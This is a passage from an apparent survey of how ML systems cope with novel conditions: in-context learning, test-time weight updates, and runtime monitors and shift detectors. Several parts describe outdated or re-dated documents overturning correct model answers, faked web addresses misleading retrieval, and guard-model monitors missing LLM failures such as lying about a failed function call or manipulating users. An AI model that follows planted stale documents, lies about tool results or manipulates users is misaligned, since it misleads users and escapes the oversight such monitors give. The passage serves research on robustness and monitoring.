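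The context must also come from the same environment as the current input, or from one that changes slowly. Two people sharing a tablet would break this condition. Gupta and colleagues also warn that a model may use context to pick out a misleading clue that predicts the answer well in some environments.

### Labelled examples and unfamiliar documents

A person using a language model can supply much more informative context, including examples with their correct answers. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) tests models that answer questions about images, giving them up to 32 worked examples. Some of the images are counterfactual, meaning that they contradict what is usually true, so a model that relied on patterns learned in training would answer incorrectly. The examples can help models overcome those patterns. The experimenters balanced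 the answers within each set of examples where possible, so that a model could not improve just by learning which answer was more common.

Documents can supply facts that no model learned in training. For *CL-bench* (2026), Dou, Zhang and colleagues had experts write 500 documents of this kind to serve as context, including the laws of fictional countries, manuals for new products and experimental data. The best of the ten models tested, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of the 1,899 tasks with the context and less than 1% without it. The ten models averaged 17.2% with the context.

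These scores look low partly because an answer has to meet every requirement on a list that averages more than 16 items. If a model met each item 92% of the time, independently of the others, it would solve only about a quarter of the tasks. In one task, a user asked for an urgent drone delivery and told the model to call a function that bypassed the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused, because the manual listed no such function, but the alternative it wrote left out the request for airspace clearance that the manual required.

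More than half of GPT-5.1's failed answers ignored something in the context, and more than 60% misapplied something. Many did both. Accuracy also fell as the documents got longer. Models did worst when they had to work out a rule from data instead of applying one stated in the document. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. In July 2026, *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* traced 95.5% of the requirements it examined to the task or its context. However, it also found that twelve methods for using context better gave only limited gains over putting the whole context in the prompt.

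### Facts that changed after training

When a fact changes, the system has to find a document with the new fact and recognise that older documents no longer apply. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 144 questions about fast-changing facts. Web search raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 48.6% to 70.1%. The two best models made most of their remaining system errors after the search, often when the right evidence was already among the results. In 76% of the cases where the benchmark's own recorded answer was at fault, the true answer had changed since it was recorded.

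They then gave a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, fixed sets of documents that always included the evidence for the right answer. They kept the amount of misleading material roughly constant and changed its type:

| Misleading documents in the context | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 70.8% |
| Outdated | 64.6% |
| Outdated and off-topic | 55.6% |
| Also old claims with new dates and invented claims, with web addresses visible | 43.1% |
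| The same documents, with web addresses hidden | 34.0% |

A model can handle outdated pages fairly well by relying on the newest one, but this fails when a newer page answers a slightly different question or someone has put a new date on an old claim. Swapping the web addresses of correct and unreliable documents lowered accuracy by 23.6 points, even though the text stayed the same. Someone who can fake a trustworthy address could therefore do a lot of damage.

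Asking GPT-5.4-mini to filter the documents before answering raised its accuracy on the most hostile set from 34.0% to 43.1%, but lowered its accuracy by about two percentage points on the set with only outdated pages. Filtering made GLM-4.7-Flash's results on the hostile sets worse. A developer therefore can't choose the best defence without some idea of what the documents will contain.

Outdated documents can also cause a model to give wrong answers to questions it answers correctly without them. Doctors once routinely prescribed beta blockers after a heart attack even if the heart still pumped normally, but the guidance later changed. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collected 317 such reversals in medicine, law, software and platform policy. Among questions answered correctly without help, adding one outdated document, with no instruction to trust it,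 caused the Llama models tested to lose 30% of their correct answers and the Qwen models 37%. Telling the models to follow the document raised these figures to 66% and 75%. In a separate test, one outdated document overturned 74 of GPT-5.5's 83 correct medical answers.

The models followed up-to-date documents in 97% to 100% of trials, so training them to trust documents less could also make them miss real changes. A better approach is to state when a document stops applying. Ahmed and colleagues showed models the same document with two different current dates, one before the guidance changed and one after. Changing the date alone made little difference. When the researchers stated the document's period of validity, the largest Qwen model switched to the right answer in all 50 cases, and the largest Llama model did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format.

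Ranking newer documents higher reduced spoiled answers by 4.6 to 10 points when the dates were accurate, but wrong dates could move outdated documents up the ranking. Whoever supplies the notices, such as a company sending outage information to its taxis, therefore needs to give each one an end date and withdraw it when it expires.

### Robots that infer their condition from recent motion

A walking robot can learn about its body and surroundings by comparing the movements it commanded with what happened. Feet that slide further than expected suggest slippery ground, and a joint that does not respond may be locked. *LocoFormer* (2025) describes a single control program that reads a long history of commands and results and can control robots it never trained on, without retraining. When the experimenters locked one knee of a four-legged robot, it switched to walking on the other three legs,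 though the program's training had included no three-legged robots. The robot also adjusted to added weight. After the experimenters cut off its lower legs, it took tens of seconds to start walking on its knees.

Those tens of seconds are one drawback, because the program keeps producing movements suited to the old body until the history shows what has changed. A few bad steps are acceptable on a laboratory floor but may not be on a staircase.

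A control program can also be given an explicit description of the robot's body. *PolyMorph* (Oh, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) gives a single program a file that lists the robot's joints and parts. In simulation, the program handles robots with two, three or four legs, including designs absent from training, and it has also controlled real four-legged robots. The description is available from the first step, but it becomes outdated if a leg breaks. The damage-detection method in *Robust Embodied Self-Identification of Morphology in Damaged Multi-Legged Robots* (2025) could help, since it uses motion readings to estimate which parts are missing or faulty. However, the damaged robot first has to walk with its normal gait to collect those readings.

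A robot can also find out what works by trying it. In *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage*, Kim (2026) has a damaged robot test promising gaits in short trials, using stored records of how each gait performed. Each trial starts where the last one left the robot, so a bad choice can make the next trial harder.

### Selecting a behaviour or learning a new one

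Kim's robot chooses from a list of stored gaits. Researchers disagree about whether a model that reads context does much the same by picking the closest match from behaviours it learned in training, or can learn something new. If it can only select, context will not help in a novel condition that requires a behaviour it didn't learn in training.

In *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) present evidence for selection. They trained small transformers on sequences of inputs and outputs from one family of functions, such as linear functions. Each sequence used a different function, so the model had to infer it from the examples. When they tested a model on another family, its error approached that of the best-fitting function from the family it had trained on. So a model trained on straight lines would predict something close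 to a flat line if it were shown points from the curve $y = x^2$ spread evenly on both sides of zero, however many points it saw.

Llama-3-8B, a language model from 2024, did little better than guessing when given examples of words matched to ten labels by a random mathematical rule. It did far better when the same ten pairs appeared repeatedly and it only had to look up the answer. A small transformer trained specifically on the harder task learned it, so the task was not impossible.

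Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, found that models can generalize beyond the tasks they were trained on. Each task was a linear rule whose ten weights define a direction in ten-dimensional space. The researchers trained transformers only on rules within a certain angle of one chosen direction, then tested them on rules in every direction. With training angles up to about 120 degrees, the models did well only within the trained range. With larger training angles, they did about equally well in every direction, including opposite the chosen one.

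An ideal selector would combine the rules from training according to how well they fit the examples, and could never arrive at a rule outside the trained range. Once the training angle reached about 45 degrees, the transformers did better than this selector on the most distant rules. A 45-degree range contains less than 1% of all directions in ten dimensions, so this is good evidence that the transformers were not only combining rules from training. But they performed equally well on all rules only after training on a 120-degree range, which contains about 94% of all directions.

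The two sets of results are compatible. Training gave the models a procedure, such as fitting a linear rule, and the examples supplied the numbers to use in it. Goddard and colleagues showed that those numbers can fall outside the trained range, but all their main tests still used a linear rule. Wang and colleagues tested models on tasks that require a different procedure. Dou and colleagues similarly say that in their document tasks, new knowledge comes from the context and the ability to reason about it comes from the model. For example, GPT-5.1 had to get the laws of an invented country from the context, but it had read many other laws in training.

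A developer therefore needs to work out whether a novel condition requires new facts or a new skill. A revised tax rate is a new fact, and a model that can already calculate tax can use it. The robot that walked on its knees is harder to classify, because knee-walking may combine movements it had practised on other bodies. Theory gives some guidance on how well a model can handle new tasks. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, the loss in performance is at most proportional to a measure of distance between the training tasks and the new ones. *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (2025) gives guarantees for certain distribution shifts. But to apply such a bound before release, a developer would need to know how far the new tasks will be from the training tasks.

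### More combinations to test

To test a model that reads documents along with each question, a tester needs a sample of questions paired with documents, rather than questions alone. Choosing 10 documents from a collection of 100 gives about 17 trillion possible sets for each question, before counting the different orders. The current date also matters, because a guideline that is right in March can be wrong by April.

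Most of these combinations will give the same answer, so testers don't need to try them all, but the type of context still matters. GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy on the same questions ranged from 70.8% to 34.0% depending on the accompanying documents. An accuracy figure therefore applies only to the mix of contexts used in the test. By the rule of three, 300 trials without a failure support a failure rate below 1% for that mix. To support the same claim separately for missing, current, stale, conflicting and hostile documents, a tester would need 300 such trials of each, or 1,500 in total.

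Faults also become harder to reproduce. A handwriting model may misread a character only after a particular series of other characters, so an engineer who saves the misread image but not the earlier ones may be unable to find the cause. However, *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that retrieving documents typically leaves no lasting change in the model. If an operator finds a bad document and deletes it, the next answer will not depend on it unless the system has stored something from it elsewhere.

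## Experiments with models that update their weights at runtime

In test-time adaptation, the inputs change the model itself, and the change can remain after the inputs are gone. Niu and colleagues class it as a form of test-time learning, as distinct from spending extra computation on one answer. That extra computation usually leaves no lasting change. The model normally isn't given the correct answers during use, so each method needs something else to guide the updates.

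### Recomputing normalisation statistics

Many image classifiers contain normalisation layers, which keep the numbers passing through the network on a standard scale. For each feature, the layer subtracts a mean $\mu$, divides by a standard deviation $\sigma$, and applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$:

$$x' = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

Normally $\mu$ and $\sigma$ come from the training data. Suppose a feature has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 in the training data, but a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1 in foggy images. A value of 4 is high for a foggy image, but the training statistics convert it to −0.5, which the later layers treat as low. Statistics recomputed from foggy images convert it to +1.

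Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, found that a few images, such as 32, were enough for this correction. The correction raised a standard classifier's accuracy from 39.2% to 48.7% on ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet test images with added noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortion. Small samples give unreliable statistics, so *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020) combines the new statistics with the old ones.

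### Training on a side task

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, trained a model on a second task that needs no human labeling. A program rotates each photograph by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and the network learns to identify the angle as well as the object. Both tasks use the same early layers. When a new photograph arrives, the system makes cropped and flipped copies, trains the shared layers on the rotation task, and then identifies the object. The standard version trains for ten steps and discards the weight changes after each photograph, while the online version trains for one step per photograph and keeps them.

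On video frames, a model that had learned both tasks but kept its weights fixed in use was 42.4% accurate. Updating the weights raised accuracy to 45.2% with the standard version and 45.4% with the online one. Accuracy on dogs rose from 15.5% to 21.6% with the standard version, but accuracy on aeroplanes did not change, probably because a photograph of an aeroplane often has no obvious right way up. Sun and colleagues proved that, for a simple class of models, the side task helps when a step that improves it also tends to improve the main task.

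### Minimising entropy

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, removed the need for a side task in training. Their method, also called Tent, recomputes the normalisation statistics and then adjusts $\gamma$ and $\beta$, which make up less than 1% of the model's parameters, to reduce the entropy of its predictions. Entropy measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability over the classes:

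$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

Suppose a classifier gives an image a 0.7 probability of being a cat and 0.3 of being a dog. The entropy of this prediction is 0.61 nats (using natural logarithms). If an update moves the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy falls to 0.33 nats. If the animal is a cat, the usual training loss, $-\ln$ of the probability given to the right answer, falls from 0.36 to 0.11. If it is a dog, the loss rises from 1.20 to 2.30. The entropy falls by the same amount in both cases because its formula does not include the right answer.

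Tent therefore relies on confident predictions usually being right. In 2020, it had an error rate of 44.0% on ImageNet-C, compared with 49.9% for recomputing the statistics alone. When a model trained on house numbers was given handwritten digits, Tent cut the error rate from 18.2% to 10.0%. But it raised the error rate from 71.3% to 79.8% for a model trained on handwritten digits and given house numbers. That model was already wrong about most images, so greater confidence probably reinforced its mistakes.

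### Collapse over long streams

Early tests of these methods were short, and usually restored the original weights before each new kind of corruption. Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, instead used streams of 7.5 million images in which one corruption gradually gave way to another, as fog might turn to rain. They said that a model had collapsed if its accuracy fell below that of the same model without adaptation. The table gives average accuracy in percent for streams of three difficulties:

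| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Recomputed statistics only | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA: restores 0.1% of the weights at each step | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA: skips uncertain and repetitive predictions | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA: ETA with a penalty for moving far from the original weights | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
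| RDumb: ETA with a full reset every 1,000 steps | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

Recomputing the statistics did not cause collapse, because each batch replaced the previous batch's statistics and errors could not build up. Among the methods that trained on their own predictions, the best was RDumb, a crude method that periodically restores the original weights. Resetting works because the model adapts quickly and decays slowly. ETA reached its best accuracy after about 12,500 images, or 200 steps, and then declined more slowly than it had improved. EATA came close to RDumb in the table, but with a different network design it scored 38.5% on the medium streams, compared with 42.0% for the unadapted model and 50.2% for RDumb.

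Collapse can be hard to predict. ETA looked stable on an earlier benchmark of 750,000 images, and its collapse showed only on the longer streams. Press and colleagues also found that the adapted weights kept growing, but the growth became obvious only after accuracy had fallen, so it would have been a poor warning sign.

Resetting also has drawbacks. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) points out that accuracy drops sharply after each reset and that one interval is unlikely to suit every stream. In *RDumb++*, Mishra (2026) resets the model when a drift score indicates that adaptation has become harmful, and reports accuracy 2 to 3 points higher than with fixed resets on the medium streams.

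### Small and class-ordered batches

A camera at a dog kennel may record only dogs for an hour. The recomputed mean then includes the features that dogs share, and the normalisation layer subtracts them. The averaging rule in the offset example failed for the same reason when 90% of cases were positive. A batch of one image is even worse because it provides little information about foggy images in general. Researchers who adapt to single images therefore often use networks that normalise each image separately.

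Changing the type of normalisation does not solve the whole problem. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (Shamsi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested one such network on corrupted images with an uneven and changing mix of classes. Its average accuracy was 30.6% without adaptation and 21.2% with Tent. With DeYO, a newer method that is more selective about which predictions it learns from, the average was 41.7%. But on images with fog, accuracy was 1.0% with DeYO and 33.6% without adaptation. A developer who compared only the averages would have chosen DeYO and missed its failure in fog.

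### The controlled study of CLIP

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, compared more than 20 methods on CLIP, the model that matches images with captions, using the same code and test conditions. Some methods update parameters. Others leave the parameters alone and store information about earlier images, or combine predictions for several altered copies of the current one. These are the results, in percent, for the unadapted model and the best method on each kind of shift:

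| Method | What changes during use | Natural shifts, such as sketches | Specialised subjects, such as aircraft types | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | Nothing | 57.2 | 63.8 | 25.5 |
| TPS | A small correction for each class | 63.0 | 65.2 | 27.4 |
| OnZeta | An estimate of how common each class is | 59.9 | 69.4 | 29.4 |
| DeYO | Normalisation parameters | 57.9 | 64.3 | 35.0 |

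Huang and colleagues attribute the pattern to what each shift changes. Noise and blur change the low-level statistics that normalisation layers control. A collection of aircraft photographs contains classes far from those in CLIP's training, and a system can learn how they are distributed only by accumulating information over many images. A developer who chose TPS for its results on natural shifts would gain 1.9 points on corrupted images, compared with 9.5 for DeYO. Choosing the right method requires knowing what kind of shift will occur, which nobody knows in advance for a novel condition.

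The study also found that giving a method more information about the image often helped as much as training it for longer. One method, TPT, makes altered copies of each image and adjusts CLIP's text prompt to suit them. Increasing the training from 1 step to 20 raised its accuracy from 52.0% to 56.1% but took about 15 times as long. Using more copies with a single step raised accuracy by almost as much, 3.8 points.

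TPT normally resets the prompt after every image. Without these resets, accuracy fell below 10% within about 2,000 images and ended near 3%.

CLIP handled class-ordered streams better, and most methods kept its accuracy close to that of the unadapted model. MOON, a method designed to use the order of the classes, reached 71.0% on the most strictly ordered stream. The order of a stream can therefore provide useful information if the developer expected the stream to be ordered.

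### How long recovery takes

In *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked how many updates a model needs after a shift before it performs acceptably again. Let $\ell$ be the task loss, which requires correct answers, and $\psi$ the proxy loss that the model can compute without them, such as entropy. Their central assumption, for weights near the original ones, is

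$$\langle \nabla\psi, \nabla\ell\rangle \;\ge\; \alpha\,\|\nabla\ell\|^2 - \zeta.$$

Each gradient $\nabla$ points in the direction that increases its loss fastest, and an update moves the weights in the direction opposite to $\nabla\psi$. $\alpha$ measures how well a step that reduces the proxy also reduces the task loss, and $\zeta$ allows for some mismatch between them.

Recovery complexity is the number of steps until the excess error falls below a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and, with high probability at any given step, stays there. When the mismatch is small enough, it is roughly

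$$\tau \approx \frac{C}{B\,\alpha^2\,\varepsilon},$$

ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. $B$ is the number of inputs in a batch, and $C$ is at least 1 and grows as successive inputs become more alike. Halving $\alpha$ makes recovery take four times as long. If $C$ is 5, a batch of 64 video frames is worth only about 13 independent images. A basic method that takes one step per batch already comes close to this limit, so a cleverer method could do much better only with better feedback or further assumptions.

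A model that recovers completely in this sense can still be inaccurate, because Zhou and colleagues measure excess error relative to the weights that minimise the proxy. At those weights $\nabla\psi$ is zero, so the assumption implies only that $\|\nabla\ell\|^2$ is at most $\zeta/\alpha$. More unlabelled data will not remove the error that remains at those weights.

Frequent changes also weaken the guarantee. If conditions change every 1,000 steps and recovery takes 200, the model could be outside the tolerance for about a fifth of the time, in addition to the small failure rate allowed after recovery. If conditions change faster than the model recovers, the guarantee never applies.

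In experiments on standard sets of corrupted images, the measured alignment between the two losses was positive, and Tent improved accuracy on all 15 types of corruption. When successive inputs were strongly correlated, the alignment became negative and Tent collapsed. Measuring the alignment requires the correct answers, so a deployed system without labels cannot check whether reducing its proxy loss still reduces its true loss. For the same reason, in Garg and colleagues' theorem, a system's accuracy cannot be determined from unlabelled inputs.

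### Several adapted models instead of one

Even when the entropy falls as intended, the resulting models may differ in accuracy. Shamsi and colleagues ran DeYO five times on blurred images, one image at a time, changing only the random seed. The final entropy was between 0.241 and 0.249 in every run, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The run with the lowest entropy had an accuracy of 34.6%. D'Amour and colleagues found the same kind of underspecification in ordinary training, but here it arises after release, when there may be no labelled data to reveal it.

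In response, they adapt several copies of the normalisation parameters at once, push the copies towards different solutions, and combine their predictions. With single images, this raised one network's average accuracy from 60.6% to as much as 63.4%. Combining copies without pushing them apart reached 62.2%, so more than half of the gain came from having several copies. But the copies can fail together. On the foggy images where DeYO scored 1.0%, two versions of the multi-copy method scored 1.9% and 4.3%, still far below the unadapted model.

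### Language models that train as they read

For a language model, the side task can be predicting the next word, because the text then shows the correct answer. Developers use this mainly to let a model retain information from long documents. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026), for example, updates only small blocks called fast weights. In the designs that *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) considers, the fast weights are specific to the sequence the model is processing, while the other weights stay fixed.

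Research on updating weights during deployment is growing quickly, and *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) found 87 papers on it. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) tests such updates on open models with 1.7 to 27 billion parameters that were not specifically trained for them. Other designs, such as TTT-E2E, train the whole model to use its updates well.

The risk increases when a model trains on text it wrote itself. In *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training*, Luo, Li and Ghanem (2026) had TTT-E2E models of three sizes process about 131,000 word pieces each, mostly of their own writing. The models then predicted passages written by people, with the updates from their own writing either kept or discarded. Keeping the updates raised the loss on those passages by 3.01 nats in the smallest model, 6.00 in the middle one and 0.40 in the largest. An increase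 of 3 nats means that the model gives the actual next word piece, on average, about a twentieth of the probability it otherwise would.

The damage came from feedback, in which the model learned from text it had written after earlier updates, rather than from machine-written text as such. When a frozen copy of the model wrote the text and a separate copy learned from it, more than 98% of the damage disappeared in the two smaller models. Updating on text written by people improved prediction.

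Resetting the fast weights after every eight chunks of text removed 94% of the damage in the smallest model, but preserved only 44% of the benefit of learning from real text. Luo and colleagues propose testing each update on a separate human-written passage and keeping the update only if the model predicts that passage at least as well as before. In the smallest model, 22 of 936 updates passed this test on streams of mostly generated text, and almost no damage remained. On real text, 89 of 113 passed.

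Another experiment tested the check on an agent that learned from its own actions in simulated household tasks. In two of three runs that kept every update, the agent completed none of 134 unfamiliar tasks. With the check, it completed 88% to 94% of them. But the check needs trustworthy material from the model's current conditions, and there may be very little of it when those conditions are new.

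Some systems do have correct answers to learn from. *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* (Faisal, 2026) describes how Jiajun Fan and colleagues gave a language model with 27 billion parameters access to its own weights and its graded answers to maths problems. The model found an internal pattern that separated finished answers from those that ran out of space, and edited its weights to weaken that pattern. Its accuracy on 490 new problems rose by 6.6 points. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Downes, 2026) adds that the researchers also had models repair deliberately broken versions of themselves, and that larger models did this better. Grades, unlike entropy, depend on whether an answer is correct, so the method suits work that someone can mark soon after it is done.

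### Assurance for a model that changes

Suppose a company tests an image classifier and then installs it at two hospitals, where it updates its weights on the images it receives. A month later the hospitals are running different models, and nobody has tested either. The same images in a different order could have produced yet another model. Hostile inputs can also steer the updates, as Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) show in *Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation*.

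Proofs have the same problem, because each proof applies to particular weights. The proof for the two-pixel network showed that its score stayed at 0.2 or above, and the threshold for "cat" was 0.1. An update that subtracts 0.15 from every score lowers the minimum to 0.05, which is below the threshold, so the property no longer holds. The original image still scores 0.65, so retesting it would not reveal the failure.

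One way to keep the proof valid is to restrict the updates. If the update rule can never lower that network's score by more than 0.05, the minimum stays at 0.15 or above, and the proof holds for every model the rule can produce. Restricting how many parameters are updated is not enough, since Tent changes less than 1% of them and still collapsed.

Another reply is to reset the model. If the system restores its original weights after every input, as in the standard version of Sun and colleagues' method, each answer depends only on those weights, the current input and any random choices in making the copies. Testers can then treat the whole procedure as one fixed model. If resets are less frequent, they have to test sequences of inputs, but they know the maximum length.

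Assessors could also approve the update procedure instead of a fixed model, much as regulators can approve change plans for medical software. They would specify which parameters may change and by how much, what data the system may learn from, and what check each update must pass. To estimate how often the procedure collapses, they would have to count each stream as one trial. By the rule of three, they would need about 300 independent streams without a collapse to rule out a collapse rate of 1%, or 2.25 billion images at 7.5 million per stream. For streams unlike those in the test, the operator needs a monitor that can detect rising error in the adapted model and restore the original weights.

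## Trials of runtime monitors and fallbacks

A runtime monitor computes a number from what the system has observed and compares it with a threshold. If the number crosses the threshold, the monitor restores old weights, stops a machine or calls a person. A stricter threshold detects more problems but interrupts normal operation more often. The fastest monitors need only one input, so they can respond before the system acts on it.

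### Scoring a single input

One common score is the classifier's highest class probability, $\max_c p(c\mid x)$, where a low value suggests an unfamiliar input. Another uses the network's features, the numbers it computes just before its answer. Developers record the average features $\mu_c$ of each class in the training data and a matrix $\Sigma$ of how the features vary together. The Mahalanobis distance

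$$d(x) = \min_c\,(e(x)-\mu_c)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\,(e(x)-\mu_c)$$

is large when the features $e(x)$ of a new input are far from every class average, relative to normal variation.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither confidence scores nor distance scores measure novelty. A classifier trained on cats and dogs learns only what separates cats from dogs, so an aeroplane with enough "dog" features may get a confident answer. A photograph showing both animals may get an unsure answer, even though it is a familiar kind of image. In the paper's tests on 14 ImageNet classifiers, confidence-based scores with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones. Distance scores can fail too. For a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, a dog image got a higher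 distance score than a familiar image only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The usual remedies have drawbacks. Developers can train several networks and treat differing predictions as a sign of novelty, but with enough familiar data the networks make the same predictions on unfamiliar inputs too. They can also train a classifier to give low-confidence predictions on sample outliers. This improved novelty detection on most of Li and colleagues' tests, but cut accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes in changed conditions. Larger models detect novel inputs better, though progress on the hardest cases is slow.

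Fang and colleagues' theorems gave reason to doubt that one detector could suit every situation. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, a 2026 comparison of five detectors, supports that doubt. It found that the best detector changed in 7 of 13 deployment settings.

In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) combined a guard model, a classifier that flags unsafe conversations with a language model, with a novelty score called Mahalanobis distance. They trained the guard on a restricted dataset, then tested it on seven kinds of failure missing from that dataset, such as lying about a failed function call. With thresholds that flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations, the guard alone caught 38.8% of the failures on average, and adding the novelty score raised this to 44.8%. The combination caught 88% of replies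 that tried to control the user but only 2% of insecure code.

The detector also flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations that the experimenters had translated into Swahili. Adding 20 Swahili examples to its data cut this to 7.6% without lowering the average detection rate. Developers can therefore remove a source of false alarms with a few added examples once they have found it.

Researchers often summarise a detector by how well it ranks unfamiliar inputs above familiar ones across all thresholds. As *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) points out, a deployed detector uses one threshold and produces false alarms at that threshold's rate. In simulated tests of a humanoid robot, *RAPT* (2026) found that several detectors ranked inputs reasonably well but detected problems poorly when false alarms were limited to 0.5% of episodes.

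### Comparing a batch with earlier data

A two-sample test asks whether a batch of new inputs could plausibly have come from the same distribution as the old ones. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2019), in *Failing Loudly*, compared such tests on images. They first reduced each image to a few numbers. For each number, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap

$$Z = \sup_z\,|F_P(z) - F_Q(z)|$$

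where $F_P(z)$ and $F_Q(z)$ are the shares of old and new values no greater than $z$. With $K$ numbers, the test reports a shift if chance alone would produce one of the gaps with probability below $0.05/K$. Dividing by $K$ keeps the total false alarm rate at 5% or less.

Another test, maximum mean discrepancy, examines all the numbers together. It uses a function $\kappa$ that measures how similar two inputs are:

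$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\kappa(x,\tilde x) + \mathbb{E}\,\kappa(x',\tilde x') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,\kappa(x,x').$$

Here $x$ and $\tilde x$ are old inputs, and $x'$ and $\tilde x'$ are new ones. The result is zero when old inputs resemble new ones as much as the inputs within each group resemble one another.

The two tests performed about equally well. Comparing the classifier's output probabilities worked best, detecting 19% of the simulated shifts from 10 images, 47% from 100 and 79% from 10,000. Small shifts were much harder to detect than large ones.

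In the spam filter example, the share of emails with links rose from 60% to 78%, so $Z$ is 0.18. Two hundred emails would almost always be enough to detect this change, but they would not show whether the filter had become more or less accurate.

Many detectable shifts do no harm. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on objects photographed from one half of a turntable's rotation and tested it on the other half. A statistical test for shift detected the change, but the classifier's accuracy barely fell. The shift test also found a difference between the standard training and test images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, because the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right.

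### From changed inputs to lost accuracy

Accuracy can also rise after a shift. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) counts a shift as harmful only if accuracy on 1,280 cases falls by more than about 4.8 percentage points, since sampling noise could explain a smaller fall. In one of its tests, a model that predicted income from 1994 census data became 9.5 points more accurate when it was switched from men to women. An alarm based on the inputs alone would have interrupted the model even though its accuracy had improved.

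How an operator should respond to a shift also depends on its cause. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes changes in the population from faults in the software that prepares the model's inputs. It reproduces both on older, labelled data to estimate the model's current performance and how much a repair would help. For example, if a laboratory has started reporting in different units, converting the units is better than retraining the model.

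A monitor can also look for inputs on which the training data do not settle the answer, an idea that Rejectron used in theory. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, do this with a method called D3M. They train a network whose last layer represents many possible classifiers instead of one. On a batch of inputs, they sample $K$ sets of answers $\hat y^{(k)}$ from it and compare each set with the main model's answers $\bar y$:

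$$\phi = \max_k \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\hat y_i^{(k)} \ne \bar y_i\right].$$

Here $m$ is the number of inputs. Before release, developers compute the disagreement $\phi$ for many batches of familiar inputs. For a false alarm rate of 10%, the monitor raises an alarm when a new batch's disagreement is higher than 90% of those values.

The table shows how often five methods detected harmful shifts from 50 inputs, in percent:

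| Method | Heart disease, other hospitals | Rebuilt CIFAR-10 test | Tumours, new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the classifier's outputs | 46 | 12 | 87 |
| Mean discrepancy with a learned similarity function | 27 | 5 | 69 |
| Train a classifier to tell old inputs from new | 98 | 4 | 59 |
| Detectron, which measures disagreement by retraining during use | 82 | 83 | 96 |
| D3M | 69 | 74 | 99 |

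Only the two disagreement methods did fairly well on all three. D3M does not need the original training data during use, but its results on heart disease varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 points. In another test, Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 and monitored it on later ones. The model's accuracy hardly fell, and D3M raised few alarms. But D3M monitors only inputs, so it cannot detect concept shift.

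### Prediction sets that widen after errors

Suppose a model forecasts tomorrow's electricity demand, and 90% of its past forecasts were within 300 megawatts of the true figure. It can then output a range of 300 megawatts on either side of its forecast. This is a conformal prediction set, and it contains the right answer about 90% of the time if future errors resemble past ones. In general, for a score $S$ that measures how badly a candidate answer $y$ fits the forecast,

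$$C_t = \{\,y : S(x_t,y) \le \hat Q(1-\alpha_t)\,\}$$

where $\hat Q(1-\alpha_t)$ is the level that a share $1-\alpha_t$ of the past scores do not exceed.

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust $\alpha_t$ after each answer arrives:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t)$$

where $\alpha$ is the target error rate, $\gamma$ is a step size, and $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the set missed the answer and 0 otherwise. With a target of 10% and their step size of 0.005, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ from 0.1 to 0.0955, which widens the next set. Each success raises it by 0.0005, so nine successes cancel one miss.

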